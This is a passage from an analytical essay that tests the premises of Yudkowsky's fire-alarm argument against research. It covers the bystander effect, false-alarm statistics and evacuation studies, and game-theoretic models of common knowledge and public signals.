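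Studies that ask people what they would do have found the effect less consistently. In *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were less likely to say they would call the police or help the victim if other bystanders were present, but the researchers found no such difference for confronting the harasser or asking others for help. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found an effect on running for help and fetching a defibrillator, but not on using it, which few people were willing to do. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* covers 17 studies of the presence of other bystanders. Some found that it discouraged people from stepping in, and others found that it encouraged them.

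### One person's chance and the crowd's

The bystander effect concerns how likely each person is to act, which is different from how likely it is that anyone will. The false newspaper story about Kitty Genovese's neighbours blurred this distinction. Stalder mentions a neighbour who shouted at the attacker to leave her alone, and Barleben and O’Mahony cite a 2007 paper by Manning and colleagues that left it unclear whether any neighbour heard her cries and failed to alert the authorities. The experimental results don't depend on the Genovese case.

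Stalder rechecked the 1981 review to find out whether victims are better off with more witnesses. He found an arithmetic error, which Nida confirmed, in the results for experiments where witnesses knew about each other but were in separate places. The reviewers had apparently added up 24 figures and divided by 23. After the correction, lone people in those experiments helped 82% of the time, while groups had an 89% chance of producing at least one helper. The correction did not affect the finding that each individual is less likely to help when others are present.

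The table shows Stalder's averages for the chance that somebody helps. The chance for each person comes from running the earlier formula backwards:

each person's chance = 1 − (1 − chance that someone helps)^(1/n)

where *n* is the number of witnesses.

| Witnesses | Apart: someone helps | Apart: each person helps | Together: someone helps | Together: each person helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 61% | 61% |
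| 2 | 87% | 64% | 51% | 30% |
| 3 | 91% | 55% | 49% | 20% |
| 5 | 93% | 41% | 58% | 16% |

When witnesses are apart, each person is half as likely to help with five witnesses as with one, but the victim is more likely to get help. Each person's chance of helping falls further when the witnesses are together, so the extra people bring the victim no clear benefit. These figures are rough because those for different group sizes come from different experiments, and those for three and five witnesses rely on only four or five results each. In the experiments with separated witnesses, the other people were usually imaginary, so the victim's chance of getting help from a group was calculated rather than observed.

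A group of three students would be as likely to report smoke as one student alone if each member had a 37% chance of reporting it, because 1 − 0.25^(1/3) ≈ 0.37. The students in the smoke groups each had about a 15% chance. In a crowd of 20, each person would need only a 7% chance. A victim can therefore be fairly safe in a large crowd even if almost everyone in it does nothing.

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander did something to calm the situation or help a victim, such as holding an aggressor back. The average scene had about 16 bystanders, and just under four of them (23%) stepped in. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.10,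 so ten more people would multiply the odds by about 2.6.

Philpot and colleagues defined intervention broadly, counting even an open-handed calming gesture, but the footage had no sound, so they missed anybody who only spoke. They used existing footage and could not vary the size of the crowd, so busier scenes may have differed in other ways. Many of the bystanders were outside bars and may have been drinking. Earlier studies based on official case files reported intervention in anywhere from 11% to 74% of incidents, and Philpot and colleagues think such records miss a lot of what bystanders do.

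They also said they had not tested whether each person was less likely to help in a bigger crowd. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues tested this in *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, using footage of violent incidents in Copenhagen, and found that each bystander was less likely to intervene when more people were present. It therefore seems that somebody in the crowd usually intervenes in street violence, even though each person is less likely to do so when the crowd is bigger.

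Evidence that at least one person in a crowd is likely to help is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's argument than it may seem. One or two people can pull a man out of a fight while everybody else watches. But everyone has to get out of a burning building, and a person who reports the smoke saves the others only if they listen. Yudkowsky's premise is about how many people stay in their chairs, so the relevant rate is how often each person responds, rather than how often at least one person does.

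### Plain danger and doubtful danger

The bystander effect shrinks when people can see that something is badly wrong, which is a more serious problem for the fire alarm argument. Fischer and colleagues found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies than in non-dangerous ones, and weaker when an attacker was present. In some dangerous emergencies, having other people around did not reduce helping at all. They suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more agitated and readier to help.

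Peter Fischer and three colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2011 review, had already tested this in an experiment published in 2006. Jarrett (2005), in *The bystander phenomenon revisited*, describes how they told 86 participants they would watch men and women flirt over a live video link. The videos were really recordings, and in the last one the man became abusive and then violent towards the woman. Some participants saw a huge man and others a scrawny one. Half of the participants watched alone, and half with an actor who shrugged and said he or she didn't want to get involved.

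| Attacker | Went to help when alone | Went to help beside the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Scrawny man | 50% | 6% |
| Huge man | 44% | 40% |

The attacker's size hardly changed what people did on their own, but it did change how much a companion influenced them. One possible reason is that a companion's shrug at a scrawny man suggests the woman is in no real danger, while a companion who won't face a huge man may be scared. If so, participants were treating the shrug as evidence, and it was much weaker evidence when the attacker was huge.

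But the experiment was small. If the researchers split the participants evenly, each percentage describes only about 21 people. The gap between 44% and 40% is then consistent with a true effect between a drop of about 34 percentage points and a rise of about 26. The experiment is decent evidence that danger weakens the effect, but it cannot show that danger removes it.

Lindegaard and colleagues, in a summary for SPSP (the Society for Personality and Social Psychology), describe using street footage to track conflicts second by second until the first bystander stepped in. A bystander was 19 times as likely to intervene when the people in the conflict were aggressive as when they were not. The type of aggression made no difference, whether it was angry gesturing, punches, or kicks to somebody on the ground. Part of this is unsurprising, since there isn't much to stop before a conflict turns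 aggressive. Still, it suggests that people respond more to learning that there is an emergency than to how bad it is.

In *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, Levine, Walton and colleagues (2025) write that the 2011 review shows the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies. In their own summary of that review, Fischer and colleagues say only that danger weakened the effect and that it disappeared in certain cases. The Copenhagen footage also shows the ordinary bystander effect in real violence.

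Levine and colleagues' case study is nevertheless a good example of bystanders who were not paralysed. The researchers counted 205 spoken interventions in under 12 minutes as police officers restrained Floyd. The bystanders were strangers to each other, challenging armed officers who mostly ignored them. Their early remarks mostly described what was happening, such as that Floyd's nose was bleeding, and demands came later. The scene was hard to mistake for something harmless.

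*A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* concludes from the camera studies that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies. That may be right about fights, but it doesn't apply to smoke under a door, where the difficulty is deciding whether the emergency is serious. Solomon, Solomon and Stone (1978) studied that difficulty in *Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency*, with one field experiment and three laboratory experiments. When the emergency was more ambiguous, people helped less and the number of bystanders made a bigger difference.

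### Whether the explanation has held up

Later research has not confirmed that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. Diffusion of responsibility has the clearest recent support, since it is the only one of the three explanations that could have operated in Oguni's experiment. Yudkowsky had dropped that explanation by 2017.

Diffusion of responsibility probably isn't enough to explain the smoke room, though. People hold back more when they can see each other. In Stalder's averages, each person in a group of three has a 55% chance of responding when the witnesses are apart and a 20% chance when they are together. The two kinds of experiment may also have staged different emergencies, which could account for some of the gap.

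The results on danger and ambiguity suggest that the extra factor is people misreading each other's reactions. A calm neighbour can convince people that smoke is steam, but not that a man being kicked on the ground is fine. Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker effect when the other bystanders were real participants than when they were passive actors. We would expect this if people rely on each other's reactions, because real participants show some worry and passive actors do not. Experiments with actors therefore exaggerate how far ordinary groups mislead themselves.

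But Yudkowsky's explanation predicts much the same results. A visibly worried neighbour is less likely to sneer. And when danger is obvious, as the maintenance man's cries made it in Clark and Word's study, there is neither doubt nor a risk of looking silly, so these cases can't separate the two explanations. The television experiment from the 1970s remains better evidence on this point than anything in the two large reviews.

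Expectations about other people matter. In *The responsive bystander*, Levine and Crowther (2008) found that people were more willing to help a female victim when more women were present, but not when more men were. Adding people of the other sex made women less likely to intervene and men more likely. If people held back simply because they had an audience, it should not matter so much who was in it.

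Grace doubts that the embarrassment is about fear in particular. She lists things she would find just as hard to do in front of a group, such as getting up from a questionnaire because hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling outside the window, even though nobody would think her a coward for that. She suggests several other explanations, including that leaving a group implicitly invites the others to follow, so if they stay put, the person has publicly tried to lead and failed.

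This idea makes a different prediction from Yudkowsky's. Suppose somebody in the smoke room says, "I'm just going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this should make leaving harder if people are afraid of looking frightened, since it admits what they want to hide, but easier if they are afraid of making a failed bid for leadership, since nobody has to follow. Grace's intuition is that it would help. An experimenter could test this by giving some participants such an excuse and seeing whether more of them left.

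### The nearest match to a slow, shared danger

Most bystander research concerns situations quite different from the one in Yudkowsky's essay. The danger he describes builds gradually, is open to argument at every stage, threatens the people who notice it, and is visible to all of them.

| Situation | Was the danger in doubt? | Who was in danger? | Could people see each other? | Was each person less likely to act in company? |
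|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke room, three students | Yes | The witnesses | Yes | Yes, much less |
| Seizure over an intercom | Partly | Someone else | No | Yes |
| Scrawny attacker on video | Partly | Someone else | Yes | Yes, much less |
| Huge attacker on video | Hardly | Someone else | Yes | Little difference |
| Giving away points online | No danger | Nobody | No | Yes |
| Street violence in Copenhagen | No | Mostly someone else | Yes | Yes |

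The smoke room is the closest match, and the version with three real students is closer than the one with actors. It is also among the least replicated results in the table. Work on ambiguity by Solomon and colleagues gives some independent reason to think the effect in such a room is larger than the average of 0.35, but not that it is as large as in the 1968 results.

The smoke-room experiment lasted only six minutes and involved strangers who had a questionnaire to finish. People who face a danger for years can discuss it with friends, look into it, and change their minds after somebody else speaks up. Abrams remembered that the people in his groups were slower to move, not that they never did. Over several years, a slow response would lead to a very different outcome from no response, and we can't tell from a six-minute experiment which to expect.

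## How people respond to real fire alarms

Yudkowsky's third premise is that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than visible smoke, and his fourth is that people respond to alarms anyway. He supported both mainly with his own experience of leaving buildings. Fire services count false alarms, and evacuation researchers have filmed and timed people who hear an alarm. Their figures largely support the third premise, but they also show that people ignore fire alarms much more often than his essay suggests.

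### How often an alarm means a fire

Fewer than 1 in 100 automatic alarm calls from non-residential buildings in London turn out to be fires, according to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*. The brigade attended 47,500 automatic alarms of all kinds in 2025, 34% of all the incidents it attended. If 1% of alarms are real, someone who has left a building for twenty of them has an 82% chance of never having encountered a fire (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so Yudkowsky's memory of alarms without fires is quite ordinary.

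The London figure could be too low, because when a fire breaks out, somebody may phone as well, and the brigade may log the phone call instead of the alarm. National figures in the housing ministry's *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (MHCLG, 2026) limit how large this error could be. Fire services in England attended 40,351 building fires that year, and 169,717 false alarms from fire alarms and other equipment. Even if an alarm had sounded at every one of those fires, only 19% of the alarms that brought out an engine would have been real. The true share is presumably well below that, since some of those buildings had no working alarm and staff reset many false alarms without calling anyone.

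False alarms of all kinds together outnumbered fires by 251,479 to 177,219. The gap has since grown, with 260,577 false alarms and 158,659 fires in the year to June 2026, according to Fire Risk Assessment Network's *fire statistics*.

Nobody seems to record how often smoke under a door turns out to be a fire. The closest measure is how often people who phone in a fire are right. In the ministry's figures, callers acting in good faith were wrong 75,941 times. If people phoned in nearly all the fires, callers were right about 70% of the time. Counting only building fires but all of the mistaken calls understates callers' accuracy, and still gives 35%. Many callers had probably seen flames, so these percentages are too high for smoke alone, but the figure for smoke could be well below 35% and still be far above 1%.

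Fire services also act on this difference. Between 7am and 8.30pm, the London Fire Brigade won't go to an automatic alarm in most workplaces until someone calls to confirm a fire. Scotland adopted a similar policy for commercial buildings in 2023. Scottish Fire and Rescue Service's *Incident statistics 2024-25 reveal house fires at record low* reports that needless call-outs to alarms fell from 17,096 to 12,189 in a year.

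### From a false-alarm rate to a chance of fire

Suppose an office has a fire once in 50 years on average and a false alarm twice a year, and that its alarm catches 90% of fires. (These figures are invented, but they give a rate close to London's.) Over 50 years the staff will hear 100 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

It would be wrong to conclude that the alarm is weak evidence in absolute terms. There are about 2.6 million ten-minute periods in 50 years, so before the alarm sounds, the odds that a fire has started in the last ten minutes are about 1 to 2.6 million. The alarm has a 90% chance of sounding if there is a fire, and about a 1 in 26,000 chance of sounding in a ten-minute period if there isn't. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 24,000:

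1 to 2,600,000 × 24,000 ≈ 1 to 110

The alarm makes a fire vastly more likely, but a fire is still unlikely because it was so improbable beforehand. Smoke would need a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 million, more than fifty times the alarm's, to raise the odds of a fire to 1 to 2. Yudkowsky's comparison still holds, though both signals are far stronger evidence than the essay's wording implies.

A 0.9% chance of fire is also high enough to justify leaving. Under the stakes imagined earlier for the smoke room, a student who ignores a real fire loses 210,000 minutes of life on average. Ignoring an alarm that has a 0.9% chance of being real therefore means an expected loss of about 1,900 minutes, while standing in a car park takes perhaps fifteen. If the danger were a hundred times smaller, the expected loss would still be about 19 minutes. So a person who cared only about the chance of fire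 would have good reason to leave when an alarm sounded, and the fact that people leave doesn't show that they needed permission. For Yudkowsky's argument to hold, people must respond *more* readily to the alarm than to smoke.

The comparison also assumes that people can see the smoke. Someone who is asleep, or six floors above the fire, can't, so for them the alarm is mainly information. *Smoke Alarms and the Human Response*, a chapter on the history of home alarms, describes a set of American mobile homes that builders fitted with smoke alarms. The homes had about as many fires as the statistics predicted, but nobody died and very few people were hurt. The result persuaded the industry to put an alarm outside the bedrooms of every new mobile home. Without an alarm, embarrassment would not have been what kept those families in bed. The London brigade also allows for people who can't see the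 fire, and still sends crews to unconfirmed alarms in homes, hotels, hospitals and prisons.

### Whether people leave

Evacuation researchers have long considered it a problem that people stay put when fire alarms sound. Guylène Proulx of the National Research Council of Canada titled a 2000 bulletin *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms*. FacilitiesNet's *3 Fire Safety Myths*, written for building managers, includes the belief that people always evacuate when an alarm sounds. It gives four common reasons why they don't, none of which is fear of looking foolish: they fail to recognise the signal, they don't know what to do about it, false alarms have made them distrust the system, or they can't hear it.

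Canada's building code requires alarms to sound a standard pattern of three pulses, which means "evacuate the building immediately", according to the standard as quoted by the research institute IRC. In *Evacuation* (Canadian Consulting Engineer, 2002), Proulx and the engineer Ken Richardson report that 94% of building occupants were not familiar with the pattern. They also report that people in large buildings tend to ignore fire alarms of any type, mostly because false alarms are frequent.

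People may respond to a fire alarm sooner if they have experienced a real fire. *Behavioural responses to fire alarm in high-rise buildings in Hong Kong* describes a survey of 327 occupants in which those who had been through a building fire seemed likely to respond sooner than those who had not. Some occupants without that experience said they would assume the alarm was false or a test. Because these findings come from a questionnaire, they show how people expect to behave.

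In drills, people do leave, but slowly. For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, Proulx (1994) filmed drills in four apartment buildings of about 100 apartments each. A memo had warned residents to expect a drill in the coming week. They started to leave between 30 seconds and more than 24 minutes after the alarm, and most of those who heard it started after about two and a half minutes. Residents of mid-rise buildings attributed such delays to getting dressed, collecting valuables, finding children and pets, or looking into the corridor or out of the window to see what was happening.

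These drills support Yudkowsky's case in one way and weaken it in another. The residents had every reason to think the alarm was only a drill, so it gave them almost no evidence of a fire. They walked out anyway, so something other than evidence of danger must have moved them. But the people who looked into the corridor first were clearly seeking more evidence, which they would not have done if the alarm had settled the matter for everyone.

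Outside drills, people take their lead from staff. NFPA Journal (2017), a fire safety magazine, discussed airport alarms that the public had ignored, although everyone in the building heard them. It described this as the expected response, because employees had done nothing to confirm that the alarms were real. The employees had heard too many false alarms and were under pressure not to disrupt the airport.

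Proulx and Richardson found the same dependence when they compared types of warning. People take a voice message most seriously, whether it comes through loudspeakers or directly from staff. Recorded messages have proved ineffective, and even dangerous, in some situations, so Proulx and Richardson want trained staff who know what to tell people. A bell and a live announcement are equally public, but people who hear the announcement also learn that someone who seems to know the facts has decided that everyone should leave.

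### An alarm and a calm companion

*Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016) is the most direct test of the fourth premise. Its experiment was modelled on the smoke-filled room, but used a fire alarm instead of smoke. Participants thought they were in a study of attention and head movements. Each stood in front of a screen in a laboratory, wearing a helmet with a tracker, and judged whether pairs of pictures matched. After ten minutes, a siren went off and a strobe flashed above the door.

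Some participants were alone. Others had an actor beside them who glanced at the alarm and went back to the pictures, shrugging if the participant asked what to do. For a third group, the actor looked at the alarm and walked out. Kinateder and Warren then repeated all three arrangements in a virtual copy of the room, with a computer-generated figure in place of the actor. Each of the six groups had 25 people. The table compares the results with the 1968 smoke results and gives 95% ranges, as before.

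| Situation | Left, or reported the smoke | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke, alone | 75% | 53% to 90% |
| Smoke, two passive actors | 10% | 0% to 45% |
| Alarm, alone | 68% | 47% to 85% |
| Alarm, one passive actor | 12% | 3% to 31% |
| Alarm, actor who left | 92% | 74% to 99% |
| Virtual alarm, alone | 36% | 18% to 57% |
| Virtual alarm, passive figure | 24% | 9% to 45% |
| Virtual alarm, figure who left | 60% | 39% to 79% |

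One calm stranger held people back from responding to a siren about as much as two had held them back from responding to smoke, with gaps of 1.6 and 2.0 standard deviations respectively. The participant and the actor could both hear the siren, and the participant saw the actor look up at it. If a fire alarm reliably makes it socially safe to leave, far more than 3 people in 25 should have left. The filmed British rerun of the smoke experiment, in which people sat beside actors while an alarm rang, also suggests that alarms don't reliably have this effect.

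The people who were alone are awkward for Yudkowsky's argument for a different reason. Seventeen of the 25 walked out, although there was no smoke. They may have cared what the experimenter thought, but they had no companion, so they didn't need an alarm to stop them worrying about what a companion would think.

Yudkowsky has a reasonable reply, which is that the actor undermined the alarm's signal. Someone who openly ignores a fire alarm shows the other person that leaving has not become the obvious thing to do, and in everyday life there may be no such person in the room. Kinateder and Warren didn't test pairs of real participants. Nearly everybody followed when the companion got up, so ordinary groups might leave quickly once one person moves. But the first mover would then be as important as the siren, and the essay attributes the effect to the siren alone.

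In the real laboratory, 20% of participants thought the alarm was part of the experiment. This can't explain the drop from 68% to 12%, because Kinateder and Warren had assigned people to the groups at random. The laboratory may still have made everyone more passive than they would be at work, since they had agreed to finish a task for someone else.

The experiment also provides some evidence about why a calm companion matters, which the smoke experiment couldn't settle. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much risk they had felt. If the actor's calm had persuaded people that nothing was wrong, those beside the passive actor should have given lower ratings. Kinateder and Warren found no reliable difference between the groups, and the ratings didn't predict who left. This weakly supports Yudkowsky's view that people stay for reasons other than their estimate of the danger. The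 support is weak because the difference between groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08) and people gave their ratings only after the experiment.

The virtual-room results give some support to the same conclusion. The figure that left influenced participants about as much as the live actor who left, but the figure that stayed had much less effect than the actor who stayed. This is roughly what we would expect if disapproval were part of what keeps people in their places, because a recording can set an example but can't disapprove of anybody. However, participants had been told that the figure replayed the previous participant and that the next participant would see them, so they did have an audience of a kind. Also, 68% of them thought that the alarm was part of the experiment.

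A calm researcher in the room can also make people less likely to react to an alarm. In *The effects of a researcher's presence during VR experiments*, Siljehav Ozimek and Nilsson (2026) sounded an alarm while 54 people answered questions in a virtual room. More of them visibly reacted when the researcher had left the real room and was watching by camera, though reacting takes much less than leaving. The study followed up a 2025 experiment by Arias and colleagues, in which some people ignored a real alarm and explained that the researcher in the room hadn't reacted or told them to stop.

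No study compares an alarm with smoke in the same room and with the same companions, which is the comparison the fourth premise needs. Real fires suggest that smoke doesn't always paralyse people who are with others. Proulx and Reid (2006) interviewed survivors of a 2003 fire in the Cook County Administration Building, in the Chicago area. The fire began in a suite occupied by four employees and a client. One employee smelled smoke, mentioned it to her co-workers, went to look, found flames on top of a bookcase in a storage room, and told the others. The employees were colleagues in their own office, not actors, and they could talk to each other and knew which smells were normal.

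### How else an alarm could work

If alarms get people out of some buildings but not others, it matters how they work. Grace considered the possible mechanisms and concluded that real fire alarms work through a mixture of them, with common knowledge playing a small part at most. The table lists six alternatives to Yudkowsky's account, each with an observation that would favour it.

| What the alarm does | Works by | What would favour it |
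|---|---|---|
| Wakes or alerts people | Evidence | Alarms save most lives among people who are asleep or far from the fire |
| Gives an impersonal reason to cite | Permission | People in company leave more readily if they can point to a detector, even one that only they heard |
| Carries an authority's order | Neither | People go where staff enforce the alarm and stay where staff ignore it, whatever the chance of fire |
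| Triggers a norm | Permission, or obligation | People who are sure the alarm is false leave anyway and disapprove of those who don't |
| Triggers an earlier commitment | Neither | People who had said they would leave do so more often, even when alone |
| Makes it unpleasant to stay | Neither | Louder alarms clear rooms faster, even when everyone knows it is a test |

Grace guesses that fire alarms help most by alerting people. When she searched for stories of alarms that had saved lives, she found people who had been asleep or in another part of the building, but nobody who had sat in smoke until the alarm went off. She admits that the second kind of story is less fun to tell, which may be why she found none. The evidence from mobile homes supports her guess. But alerting can't explain what happens in a meeting room where everyone is awake, which is the case Yudkowsky cares about.

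For that case, Grace puts more weight on the impersonal reason. Her friends might find her foolish if she got up to look for a fire because she thought she smelled smoke, but nobody would mind if an alarm had gone off, because she would no longer be relying on her own sense of smell. She compares this to a hypochondriac having a good pulse oximeter. Her account is close to Yudkowsky's, since the alarm makes caution socially acceptable, but it doesn't require everybody to know that everybody knows. One person can show the reading to the rest, and a slightly better reading helps slightly more. Grace thinks the reason needn't even concern fire, and that a frail mother who insisted on being taken outside, or free beer in the garden, would work just as well.

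An alarm in a shared house gives people a respectable, impersonal reason to look around, but Grace says she would still feel silly standing outside and calling the fire brigade. In a university dormitory, she would simply leave. The sound means roughly the same thing in both places, so this difference counts against the idea that people have common knowledge that an alarm means it is time to go. Authority would explain the difference, because a dormitory has officials who will make a fuss if you stay.

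Authority also has the best support from the studies. Passengers stayed when airport staff did, and Arias's participants waited for the researcher. Grace describes another filmed experiment in which people who heard an alarm sat and grew nervous, some assuming that someone would lead them out if it was important. They left promptly when a person in a vest told them to. Authority works by making staying more trouble than leaving, rather than by providing evidence or, strictly, permission. But it gives permission as a by-product, since nobody looks frightened for obeying the warden.

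Grace notices that this doesn't explain why somebody in authority was willing to take the danger seriously. She answers that officials follow a protocol, which was written long before any fire, when caution didn't make anyone look scared.

A norm would explain why residents left their apartments for an announced drill, and why people followed an actor out even though they rated the risk no higher. Obedience to authority would also explain both, so these observations can't show which was responsible. An experimenter could test this by sounding an alarm where people have a strong habit of leaving but no staff are present, and seeing whether they still leave.

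The other two mechanisms, advance commitment and noise, look weaker. Grace mentions that a person might say in advance, "I'm not worried about this smoke, but if the alarm goes off I'll go outside", and then feel bound by it, but she doubts that this is a big part of how alarms work. She also remembers fleeing an Oxford dormitory many times because the alarm sounded horrible, with little thought of fire. But in Kinateder and Warren's laboratory, everyone heard the same siren, and the share who left ranged from 12% to 92% depending on what their companion did. Noise may empty a room if nothing holds people there, but in this experiment it had less influence than a companion who shrugged at some pictures.

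### What drills add

A pulsing siren means nothing to people until someone teaches them how to respond, which is part of Grace's point when she stresses that alarms are built. Proulx and Richardson recommend regular drills to shorten the delay before people move. They also recommend that managers explain what set off each alarm, so that people trust the next one.

Drills offer a way to separate the effect of evidence from that of the other mechanisms. Suppose the office described earlier adds two unannounced drills a year. Its staff now hear 200 alarms without a fire in 50 years, and the chance that any given alarm is real falls from 0.9% to about 0.45%. Drills should make people slower to leave if they respond only to the evidence, but quicker if they leave because they have learned that everyone does or because a warden will chase them out. The practice of holding drills rests on the assumption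 that habit and authority outweigh the weaker evidence, although Proulx and Richardson give no figures comparing buildings with and without drills.

False alarms from faulty equipment weaken an alarm as evidence of fire just as much, and they teach nobody anything. Proulx and Richardson cite figures in which American fire departments blamed malfunctions for 45% of nuisance alarms, and they think reliable equipment could halve the total. In the imaginary office, halving the false alarms would double the chance that an alarm was real, to about 1.8%. The staff would also see each other do nothing on dozens fewer occasions.

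Yudkowsky's third premise holds up well for people who are awake and can see the smoke. The fourth should be rewritten to say that people respond to a fire alarm when drills have taught them to leave, when staff reinforce the alarm, or when somebody near them leaves first. Universities and large offices often provide all of these conditions, so someone who has spent his life in such buildings could easily come to think that the siren alone makes people leave.

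## What common knowledge adds to evidence

Yudkowsky's fifth premise is that a fire alarm works by creating common knowledge that it is socially safe to react. People ignore alarms too often for that to be the full explanation, but common knowledge could still be part of why alarms work when they do. Game theorists have worked out when common knowledge should change what sensible people do, and psychologists have tested some of their predictions. Common knowledge makes people more willing to act when nobody wants to act alone, but it can make each person less likely to act when one person's action is enough for everybody.

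### Leaving only if the other leaves

Ann and Ben share an office, and both smell smoke. Compared with staying put, each would gain 1 unit if they left together and lose 4 by walking out alone and looking foolish. These figures are invented, and the table gives Ann's payoff first.

| | Ben leaves | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves | 1, 1 | −4, 0 |
| Ann stays | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

If Ann thinks there is a chance *q* that Ben will leave, then leaving is worthwhile for her only if

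q × 1 − (1 − q) × 4 > 0

which means that *q* must be above 0.8.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 70% chance that Ben has noticed the smell. He won't leave if he hasn't noticed it, so *q* is at most 0.7 and she stays. Now suppose she sees him sniff the air, but he doesn't see her watching. She is now sure that he has noticed, but if he thinks there is only a 70% chance that *she* has noticed, he will stay. Ann can work this out, so she stays too. Both know about the smoke, and Ann knows that Ben knows, but neither leaves. If Ben had seen her watching without her realising it, he would know that she had noticed, but she wouldn't know that he knew, so both would still stay.

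If Ann says "I can smell smoke", she removes the doubt at every step at once. Ann and Ben can now leave together, but common knowledge of the smoke doesn't ensure that they will, because each will leave only if they expect the other to leave. Most of Kinateder and Warren's participants stayed, even though they could hear the siren as plainly as the actor beside them could. Ann and Ben need common knowledge that it is time to go, which is the better of the two descriptions of a fire alarm's role in Yudkowsky's essay.

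Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, tested whether people are sensitive to these differences. Participants played a butcher or a baker who could work alone for a guaranteed profit, or make hot dogs or buns for a bigger profit that depended on the partner making the other half. A messenger told some participants that conditions were good for working together and gave them varying information about what their partner knew. Others heard about the conditions over a loudspeaker that everybody could hear. The table shows the lead author's summary of the results, from Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), beside a 2019 replication by Peters and colleagues.

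| What the participant knew | Chose to work together, 2014 | Chose to work together, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions are good | about 15% | 39% |
| My partner knows that too | about 50% | 43% |
| My partner also knows that I know | about 50% | 55% |
| Everyone heard the loudspeaker | about 85% | 70% |

The replication found the same order but smaller differences. It had 247 participants after the researchers excluded another 345. If they split the participants evenly, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 55% and 70% about 8% of the time. Chance would produce the whole pattern much less often (p = 0.002). Common knowledge seems to help people coordinate, although its advantage over "he knows that I know" may be smaller than the original figures suggest.

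These experiments isolate the social effect of a signal well. The messenger and the loudspeaker delivered the same fact about the market, so only what participants could assume about each other differed. However, participants who acted alone risked money, while Ann risks embarrassment, and the theory treats these as the same kind of loss.

Embarrassment may depend on common knowledge as well as on being watched. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a talk by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, describes an experiment in which people had to sing an Adele song to judges who appeared on a video feed. Some singers thought the judges didn't know that the singer could see them. Others thought the feed ran both ways and that everybody knew it. The second group was much more embarrassed, though the judges were watching both groups.

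Publicity makes an act easier only if people accept the act, and it makes an awkward act more awkward. An alarm therefore helps only if it makes it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. A student who stood up in the smoke-filled room would have made his own worry common knowledge, but everyone else's would have stayed private.

### How a weak public signal can outweigh stronger evidence

Ann and Ben have only two options, and they know about the smoke for certain. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analyses a more general case, in which many people each choose how strongly to respond to something they can't observe directly, such as the state of the economy. Each person wants their response to fit the truth but also to be close to the average response.

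Each person has two pieces of information. One is a public signal, which everybody sees and knows that everybody sees. The other is a private signal that nobody else can see. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a precise signal is rarely far out. Call the public signal's precision α and the private signal's precision β. Somebody who cared only about the truth would weight the two by their precision, giving the public signal a weight of

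α / (α + β)

Now let *r*, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much people care about matching others. Each person's best response is (1 − r) times their estimate of the truth plus *r* times their estimate of the average response. To find the outcome, suppose everybody gives their private signal a weight of *k*. I can't see other people's private signals, and my best guess at them is my own estimate of the truth, in which my private signal has a weight of β/(α + β). The weight that suits me is therefore

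k = (1 − r + rk) × β / (α + β)

Solving for *k* gives β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r)). The public signal gets the rest:

α / (α + β(1 − r))

Suppose that private signals are four times as precise as the public one (α = 1 and β = 4), and that people care a lot about matching each other (r = 0.8). If they treated the signals only as evidence, they would give the public signal a weight of 1/5, or 0.20. Because they also want to match each other, they give it a weight of 1/(1 + 4 × 0.2) = 1/1.8, or about 0.56, which is more than they give their more precise private signals.

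| Motive to match others (*r*) | Weight on the public signal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 83% |

Morris and Shin explain the result by what people expect of each other. With the same figures, my private signal has a weight of 80% in my own estimate of the truth. Its weight falls to 64% in my estimate of what other people think, because they can't see it and I can only guess that theirs are similar. It falls to 51% in my estimate of what they think other people think, and keeps shrinking with each further step. The public signal is the only one I can be sure everybody sees, so the more I care about matching the group, the more I rely on it.

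Suppose people are rating how seriously to take a danger, from 0 to 100. Their private evidence points to 20 and a public alarm points to 80. If they treat the alarm only as more evidence, they will settle on 32, but if they also want to match each other, they will settle on 53. If the private evidence instead points to 80 and a public reassurance points to 20, people who want to match each other will settle on 47, although the evidence supports 68. The wish to match each other can therefore make people less concerned than the evidence warrants after a calm official statement, just as it can make them more concerned after an alarm.

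This is the best theoretical support for Yudkowsky's fifth premise, because it shows that sensible people could respond more to an alarm than to smoke, even when the smoke is stronger evidence of fire. But *r* covers any reason for wanting to match others, including obedience or a dislike of waiting outside alone, so the model doesn't show that the reason is fear of looking foolish.

The comparison also requires smoke to be private, and Grace doubts that it is. People who are paying enough attention to see you leave a room have probably seen the smoke too. If they haven't, they have no reason to think you are leaving because you are frightened. The best reply, which Grace also suggests, is that everybody can see the smoke but nobody knows how the others have interpreted it. Somebody who thinks there is a 5% risk of fire may worry that her friends will think she is fleeing a 0.01% risk. She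 might be more willing to leave if a 1% risk were common knowledge. Grace doubts that alarms work like this in practice, because people don't know how likely a fire is when an alarm sounds.

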